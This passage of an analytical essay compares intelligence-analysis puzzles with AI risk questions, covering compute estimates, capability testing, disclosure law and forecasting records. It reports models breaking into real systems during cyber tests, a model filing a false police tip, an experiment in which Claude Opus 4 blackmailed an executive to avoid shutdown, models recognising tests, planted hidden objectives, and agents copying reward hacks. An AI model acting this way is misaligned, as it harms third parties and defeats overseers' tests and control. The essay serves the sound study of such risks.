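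The agencies had also considered what Saddam would do with such weapons. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) quotes Pillar, who writes that the agencies thought Saddam was unlikely to use the weapons against the United States or give them to terrorists unless the Americans invaded to overthrow him. This is a forecast about a mystery with a clearly stated condition, but nobody can check its accuracy because Saddam had no such weapons.

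The largest mystery, what would follow the invasion, was outside the scope of all three inquiries. The Senate committee did not publish its report on the agencies' forecasts for post-war Iraq until May 2007, four years after the invasion.

### Whether better intelligence would have changed events

An inquiry usually has to judge whether the errors it found made a difference, and these judgments are the hardest of its conclusions to test. The 9/11 Commission thought that the FBI might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi with more resources, though it would have needed luck as well as skill. Some FBI witnesses said that agents who found the two men could only have followed them onto their plane. The Commission replied that the government could have held the men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and that their detention could have derailed the plan.

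The 9/11 Commission thought it unlikely that keeping the two men out of the country by watchlisting them would have been enough to prevent the attacks. Neither was a pilot, and al Qaeda had adapted when other members failed to enter. The Commission also reports that Clarke admitted his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the new administration had accepted it at once.

The Independent's *The '20th hijacker' and another missed chance* reports that the Commission had evidence that bin Laden might have called off the operation if he had heard about Moussaoui's arrest. But the Lawrence Journal-World reports that bin Laden's top advisers wanted to cancel at the last moment and he overruled them, which suggests he might have gone ahead anyway. Much of what the Commission knew about the planners' thinking came from interrogation reports. Its staff could not question the prisoners,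 so they could not easily judge whether an answer was carefully considered or just convenient.

The effect of better intelligence on the Iraq war is just as uncertain. Jervis doubts that any estimate faithful to the available information would have changed the decision. He may well be right about President Bush, but Congress also had to vote. The Senate authorised the war by 77 votes to 23 the same month the agencies finished their estimate, so 28 senators would have had to change sides to defeat it. A more doubtful estimate would probably have moved some of them, but there is no good way to work out how many.

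## AI risk questions that have an answer now

Arguments about AI risk are largely about the future, but some of the questions in them already have answers that somebody may be able to get, as the question about Iraq's weapons did in 2002. The table lists the main questions of this kind.

| Question | Who holds the answer | How outsiders could get it |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power does a developer have? | The developer, its landlords and its chip suppliers | Satellite images, sales figures or an audit |
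| What can a current model do? | Often nobody, until somebody tests it | Tests with full access to the model |
| What incidents have occurred? | The developer, in its logs, and sometimes the victim | Searches of the logs, or a duty to report |
| What did a company know, and when? | Its staff, in messages and internal reports | Reviewers with inside access, whistleblowers or courts |
| Does a model have aims its developers did not intend? | Perhaps nobody | Experiments on the model and its training |

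### Computing power

Developers need very large numbers of specialised chips to train and run the strongest models. Epoch AI, a research group, counts these chips much as American analysts once counted Soviet missiles. It studies data centres using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building shows roughly how much power the chips inside can draw. Epoch's researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the units can remove.

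In an invented example, a photograph of a building shows 200 cooling units, each of which can probably remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, for a total of 300 megawatts. If the owner installed a fifth more cooling than the chips need, the building needs only 250 megawatts. If each chip and its share of the other equipment draws 1.5 kilowatts, the building holds about 167,000 chips. But each cooling unit might remove as little as 1 megawatt or as much as 2, and each chip might need 2 kilowatts. The count could then be anywhere from about 83,000 to 222,000 chips. The photograph shows that the building exists, but an estimate of how many chips it holds could be far off.

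Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips mainly from sales, by dividing chipmakers' revenue by estimated prices. If the real price was 20 percent below the estimate, the real number of chips is 25 percent higher than estimated.

Neither method shows who is using the chips or what for, just as a photograph of a Soviet missile didn't show how many warheads it carried. The owner of a data centre may rent it to two developers, who each use some chips for training and some for serving customers. The developers' records would show nearly all of this. The European Union's AI Act already makes most developers of general-purpose models document the computing power they used in training and show regulators the figures on request.

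### What a current model can do

An untested model is like Treverton's undrilled oil field, because it has definite abilities that nobody has recorded. Testing can reveal them, but it is much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that fails a task today may succeed next month with better tools or more time. A model that passes every task in a test could be slightly or far better than the test requires. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has run into these difficulties. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

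The question of how much better one model is than another is even less well defined. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of a fixed size, the way a thermometer has degrees. There is a definite answer to whether a model can find a particular flaw in a program, but the answer to whether this year's improvement was twice last year's may depend on the test used.

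For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, interviewing researchers and reading internal data to find out how fast the company was improving its models. They concluded that it was probably improving them about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main benchmark gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with a statistical range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

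Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Publishing that evidence would help, but perhaps less than expected, since, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. METR also guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. How much AI contributed is a question about the past, so it counts as a puzzle, but no file contains the answer, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

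### What has happened, and who knew

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, and found three incidents.

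Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, a break-in from January. The search had missed a set of transcripts, including the one that recorded the break-in, and staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR. The answer had been in the company's own files for about seven months without anybody knowing, much as the National Security Agency had the means to identify Nawaf al-Hazmi and never looked.

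Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but finding four known cases is a small test of a search. A search that misses one such incident in five would still find all four about 41 percent of the time. (One that misses half would do so only 6 percent of the time.)

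A less serious incident that summer raised the question of what the company knew and when. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms.

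The website marked Claude's false tip as spam, and no detective saw it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the Philadelphia police first heard of it on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. Two days later the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also describes models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and getting round a restriction to reach data that cost money. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Dated internal messages would show whether the delay was in detecting the tip or reporting it. If Anthropic found the tip only in October, its monitoring was slow. If it found the tip in August, the monitoring worked reasonably well and somebody was slow to tell the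 police.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that as of July its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that their developers did not intend. The reviewers read the company's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, but they were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR published it after minor changes that did not affect its conclusions.

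Public and private versions can also differ in emphasis. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but anyone who relied on it would have thought the company was further below a factor of two, and more certain of being below it, than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those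 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Investigators who get only part of the record may reach the wrong answer. In July, agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and estimated that about 700 agents had taken part. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the AI agents helping the researchers read the transcripts repeatedly left out evidence and were overconfident, and that major findings emerged only after OpenAI provided more complete data.

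### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on these questions. Developers of the models that take the most computing power must publish a report when they release one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety procedures and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must say what kind of information they removed and why. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

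A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if somebody's life is in immediate danger. The definition is narrow and covers only deaths and injuries from a model that has escaped control or from stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophe, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A fake tip in a spam folder would not qualify. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that misses an incident because it doesn't search its transcripts has no deadline to report it. The reports go to the state, not to the public.

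In Europe, the AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models test them and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. New York's governor signed a law similar to California's in December 2025, which gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

State laws may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would have overridden much state law. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. The two positions are compatible, since a company may want strong rules but only one set of them.

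### Whether a model has unintended aims

Whether a model has a particular aim is the hardest of these questions to classify. A finished model is a fixed set of numbers. Together with its instructions, its tools and some randomness, those numbers determine how often it will do a given thing in a given situation. If an aim is just a tendency to act in a certain way, the question has an answer now. Testers can also run the same model from the same starting point a thousand times, which intelligence analysts could not do when judging Stalin's intentions.

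The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, learned a fact of this kind by accident. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent.

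We can't tell from the rate why the model did it. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models' instructions had described a simulation without internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* concludes that the model simply believed this. Anthropic at first gave Congress a similar explanation, writing that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back that letter, according to a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes.

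One experiment gave a reason to doubt that the models attacked only because they thought the situation wasn't real. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, then let Mythos 5 continue. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and attacked anyway. However, the models in these incidents never tried to do anything except solve the exercise, never hid what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop. This looks more like disregard for limits than a plan of their own.

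Whether the model has an aim in any fuller sense may have no definite answer. "It wants to finish the task" and "it wants whatever its graders reward" describe the same behaviour until finishing the task and pleasing the graders require different actions. If the model then sometimes does one and sometimes the other, depending on how the instructions are worded, there may be no further fact about which it really wants. In that case the question is neither a puzzle, because it has no answer now, nor a mystery, because waiting won't settle it. The remedy is to ask a narrower question, such as whether this model, with these tools, would switch off its monitor to finish a task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly does this by assessing pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

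Researchers have also built models with a hidden aim that they planted themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model and had no access to its internal numbers or training data. So a model's aim can be a puzzle, and access helps to solve it, at least when researchers have planted a clear aim, though aims that arise on their own may be messier.

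### Models that recognise tests

All these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues assembled 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group.

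Whether a model believes its situation is real seems to affect how it behaves. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a model working at a fictional company learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it said it was a test. This is a correlation, and the model may have been more likely to call a scenario a test when the scenario was less tempting. Anthropic has since reported substantial reductions in this behaviour on the original blackmail tests, but those results are hard to interpret if the models can recognise the tests.

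If a model misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it takes a situation to be real and 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test, the rate a laboratory measures depends on how convincing its tests are. A laboratory with crude tests, which the model recognises four times in five, measures a rate of 2.8 percent. Another laboratory, with tests the model recognises three times in ten, measures 7.3 percent. Both have tested the same model and done the arithmetic correctly. How often the model misbehaves with real customers is still a fact, close to 10 percent, but neither laboratory has measured it.

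Passing a test is weak evidence that a model has no harmful aim if the model recognises the test. Testers might start with a 10 percent suspicion that a model has such an aim. If a model with a harmful aim would pass an unrecognised test only one time in five, a pass lowers their suspicion to about 2 percent. If it would recognise the test and pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers their suspicion only to about 9 percent.

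India's nuclear programme became harder to monitor after American diplomats showed India what their satellites could see. A developer that trains a model against its own tests may similarly be teaching it what the tests look like. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. Its main disagreement concerned evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, which might have weakened the company's assessment of the model's alignment. Anthropic lists among the limits of its August report that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Testers also look for signs of suspicion in models' written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to how models reach their answers.

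### How much better measurement would settle

Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify, and that producing and publishing more evidence matters more than auditing. If companies published more evidence, competitors could copy methods that work, scientists outside the companies, who gain much less from rapid progress, could join the debate, and readers could tell careful evaluators from friendly ones. The White House, however, has decided not to publicly release its own framework for evaluating the strongest models, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

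More disclosure would settle many questions about the risk from current AI systems. People now argue over whether Anthropic's monitoring is any good largely by guessing what was redacted, and METR changed its view of the monitoring after reading a few withheld examples. The usual objection is that disclosure about current systems reveals little about later ones, which are what people mostly fear. Cotra concedes much of this, writing that nobody can confidently bound the risk even over a few months, because AI may suddenly speed up its own development.

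Such facts can go out of date quickly. In a review published on 20 October, METR judged the risk low mainly because the models couldn't do enough damage, and that is the part of the answer most certain to change. The review covered the models of mid-July, so it was already about three months behind when it came out, whereas a count of Soviet missile silos would still have been nearly right after that long.

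But the reply is too strong. Companies change more slowly than their models do, so whether a developer searches its logs and how quickly it calls the police are reasonable guides to how it will handle the next model. Evidence about methods also carries over, although a test's failures are more informative than its successes. There is little reason to trust a test for hidden aims on stronger models if it fails on today's, and even a test that works today may fail later because a stronger model recognises it.

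## AI risk questions that depend on future choices

Most worries about AI concern models that nobody has built yet, so a government can learn only so much from today's logs and data centres. The table lists four questions about the future of AI, the factors that will decide each one, and the people who control those factors.

| Question | What will decide it | Who controls that |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI automate AI research? | How far better AI can speed up research without more chips, and how many chips developers buy | Developers and chipmakers in part; the rest depends on how the technology works |
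| Will developers slow down? | Rivals' progress, investors, incidents and the law | Company leaders, boards and legislators |
| How will states respond? | Elections, incidents and what rival states do | Mainly Washington and Beijing |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe? | All of the above, plus the aims of future models and the safeguards around them | Nobody alone |

The question about automated research depends partly on how the technology works, which nobody gets to choose. Better AI can make AI research more efficient, and that research then produces better AI. The main unknown is whether this loop would keep speeding up or gradually stop if developers had no more chips to add. Researchers call the first outcome a software-only singularity.

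When AI helps improve AI, small differences in the feedback loop can greatly change the speed of progress. Suppose AI's ability to do research first doubles in six months. If each doubling then takes 20 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 27 months. If each takes 20 percent more time, ten doublings take about 13 years. The true ratio between successive doubling times may already have a definite value, like the amount of oil in Treverton's undrilled field, but the only known way to find it is to do the research.

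In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked two researchers how likely it was that a runaway loop would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance at about 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50 percent. Kokotajlo also thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, whereas Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

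Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than those dates suggest. Erdil's 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, so one piece of evidence four times as likely if Kokotajlo was right than if he was wrong would bring Erdil to even odds. Both thought the danger was serious enough that governments need a plan for it.

Patel had also asked three other AI researchers what the most likely reason would be if no such explosion had happened by 2036. According to 张's Chinese summary of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Beren Millidge thought models might excel on every benchmark but still cope badly with the real world. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected that new models would still impress people at first and then seem dull because of their poor judgement. Charlie O'Neill thought today's methods might reach a limit and AI might be unable to invent better ones. Identifying these possibilities is framing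 in Treverton's sense, and outsiders can watch for all three.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts of AI progress, including his own, with what had happened by October.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
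| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
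| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best record on political questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's group that described an especially fast takeoff, has been one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. But it underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

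The misses share a cause, so the record is a little less bad than it looks in the table. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, and forecasters who had bet against it were wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together. That is closer to one large error than to six separate ones. If progress had slowed, the same people might have looked too bold.

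Todd writes that his own numbers often fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Such a forecast is almost certain to be wrong. In a hypothetical case, a model will score 90 percent on a test if the fast trend continues and 20 percent if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. A forecast of 55 percent will be 35 points off either way. Giving both cases with even odds would tell readers much more, and after a few months of results they could see which case was coming true.

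By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected this mistake and his forecasts had improved. He could correct it because new benchmark scores arrive every few weeks. Most of the forecasters also correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on output or jobs by now. But a good record of forecasting test scores or revenue is weak evidence that someone can predict what a president or a company board will decide.

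### What would change people's minds

Nobody can score forecasts of an AI catastrophe, so researchers have asked what evidence would reduce the disagreement between opposing forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, with Tetlock among the researchers, ran such a study in April and May 2023 and published it in 2024. It recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts and argued. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried participant spent 31.

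The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Between the start and end of the study, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The arguments did not cause all of these small changes. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

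The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. Even this question is ambiguous, because an AI could avoid shutdown in one sense by renting space for its copies from several cloud companies, but breaking into well-guarded data centres would be much harder.

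The institute compared its cruxes with an oracle that told people whether the catastrophe would happen. For at least half of each group, it found a question that was at least 5 to 10 percent as informative as the oracle. The resolvable share can be calculated from its worked example. A worried forecaster starts with a 25 percent estimate of the probability of catastrophe. An event with a one-in-five chance of happening by 2030 would lower that estimate to 6.2 percent, and if the event didn't happen, the estimate would rise to 29.7 percent. Learning the answer would reduce the forecaster's uncertainty from 0.81 bits to an average of 0.77 bits, or by about 5 percent. For a sceptic who starts at 1 percent and would move to 3.37 or 0.41 percent, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 9 percent. By comparison, the spy in the invented nuclear workshop removed 27 percent of the uncertainty.

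These facts won't exist until about 2030, so the share of the uncertainty that anyone could resolve today is probably even smaller. But the figures come from the participants' own probabilities and cover one question at a time. Several answers together would remove more uncertainty, though less than the sum of their separate shares, because the answers would overlap. The figures also leave out any questions the participants didn't think of.

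The sceptics and the worried group disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030. They differed over when AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of severe harm, including but not limited to extinction, was 30 percent, and the worried group's was 40 percent.

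Both sides can also learn something from a fact and remain far apart. Moving a sceptic from 0.12 percent to 20 percent would take evidence about 200 times as likely if the worried group was right as if it was wrong, and a single finding about a current model is unlikely to be that strong. The corresponding figure for Erdil and Kokotajlo is four times.

Later research has not closed the gap. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast and also concluded that people differ mainly over causes and forecasts, not morals. The Forecasting Research Institute has checked the short-term questions from its larger 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. On these, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters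 and specialists about equally accurate overall, which gives no reason to trust one group over the other about 2100.

Estimates of catastrophe still "vary wildly", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The paper contrasts Dario Amodei's estimate of 25 percent for human extinction within a few decades with an expert panel's 2 percent for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Part of that gap exists because the two estimates cover different events and periods.

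The Forecasting Research Institute now has AI models forecast these risks every week. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) also includes their forecasts of how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers do not yet know how far this success extends to unusual ones. Forecasts of a catastrophe are equally hard to score whether an AI or a person makes them.

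### Agents that copy one another

Developers often run AI agents in teams, and a team can behave very differently from its members working alone. Large groups of agents are likely to raise complexities, since nobody can list everything they might do. Researchers can still test some of their behaviour by experiment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six frontier models.

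Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When agents built on one model worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw cheating code marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

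A low rate of cheating can matter more in a team of AI agents than it seems to. If 16 agents start out independently and each has a 7 percent chance of cheating, there is a 69 percent chance that at least one will cheat. If an automatic check accepts that cheat and shows it to the other agents, most of them may copy it in the next round. A developer who had tested the model only on its own and found it honest 93 percent of the time would be badly misled about the team.

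Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated, perhaps because they could learn a method even from a rejected cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after a second. Once a cheat had been accepted into the record, however, 82 percent of agents cheated even after a warning.

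Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share who cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. When Vaid gave the networks a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule.

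How a given model behaves in a given set-up is a puzzle, and Vaid solved several by running the models. The answers depended on details. Among agents with no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. How teams of agents behave in 2028 will depend on which models companies use, how they word the instructions and what their checks accept. Companies can use the experiments to see which of these choices need care, although the experiments cover a narrow case, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

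### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He did so in a sequel to his September essay, which had called for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that the company wanted better security and alignment before training the model, and that no incident prompted the delay.

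Before Anthropic's leaders decided to delay training, there was no decision for a spy to steal. Between the decision and the announcement, whether the company had decided to delay was a puzzle that a well-placed employee could have solved. The actual start date is still partly a mystery, because "at least six weeks" leaves room for another decision.

The six-week delay probably makes little difference overall. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. The effect is this small largely because the company's other research continues.

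Waiting periods, which bar a developer from using a new AI model for its own research until some time has passed, do better in the same model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by an estimated two weeks or so, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for a law, the estimated delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These longer estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. All the estimates are medians of wide ranges.

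The effect of a delay on overall risk also depends on rivals. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The whole field slows if the others copy the delay, but if they use the time to catch up, Anthropic loses some of its influence and the field hardly slows. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects good practices to spread because recruits tell other companies that those practices are why they chose Anthropic. He gives no figures, and a longer delay sets a rival back more than most of the practices a recruit might praise.

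In the same essay, Amodei argues that AI risk depends on what people do, and he objects to treating it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a good reason to attach conditions to forecasts. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, estimates a one in three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, assuming that nobody slows down. A reader who accepts that estimate, but thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a slowdown that would cut the danger to one in ten, should put the overall figure at 24 percent.

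Governments have the same difficulty with one another. Lifland argues that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead over China is far too short to allow this without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop superintelligent AI first. But he supports coordination with China, and praises the White House for setting up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents.

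Beijing's response depends partly on Washington's, which depends on what Washington expects from Beijing. Harold Brown complained that the Soviet Union kept building weapons whether America built or cut. It would be useful to know whether China would do the same with AI, but no one can say. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety researcher, called in November for a pause in training the strongest models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". Only the technical part of this problem is a puzzle. Engineers could establish a good deal about how large a training run inspectors can detect, and with how much intrusion, but not whether Chinese or American leaders would ever let the inspectors in.

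### Whether governments should use the numbers

Computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say that a government should give people reasons when it restricts what they may do, and that no reasons support these estimates. Unlike Kay and King, they don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability.

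A forecaster could base an estimate on past cases, as Knight's insurer does, or on a theory. Astronomers use both for asteroids, drawing on thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones strike. An AI catastrophe has no comparable cases and no agreed theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard estimates of its probability as guesses. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

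They also argue that a good track record can't make such a guess credible. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Distinguishing this forecaster from a perfect one would take around a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and around a trillion with a Brier score.

This point is sound for tiny risks but less relevant to the larger estimates in the dispute. Forecasters who give a 20 percent chance to things that almost never happen are easy to identify. If 20 independent events of that kind all fail to occur, the forecaster is either badly calibrated or has had a run of luck that happens about 1 percent of the time. There aren't 20 events comparable to an AI catastrophe, so the argument rests mostly on the lack of past cases.

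Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who did give weight to the estimates should prefer the forecasting experts to the AI experts, but by Todd's account, superforecasters then did worse than AI experts at predicting AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor did accept that forecasts of milestones could help policy, since people can score them. They may be right even though many milestone forecasts were wrong, because people can now see the direction of the errors.

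Forecasters reply that governments can't make decisions without some view of how likely different outcomes are. Narayanan and Kapoor express such a view themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction.

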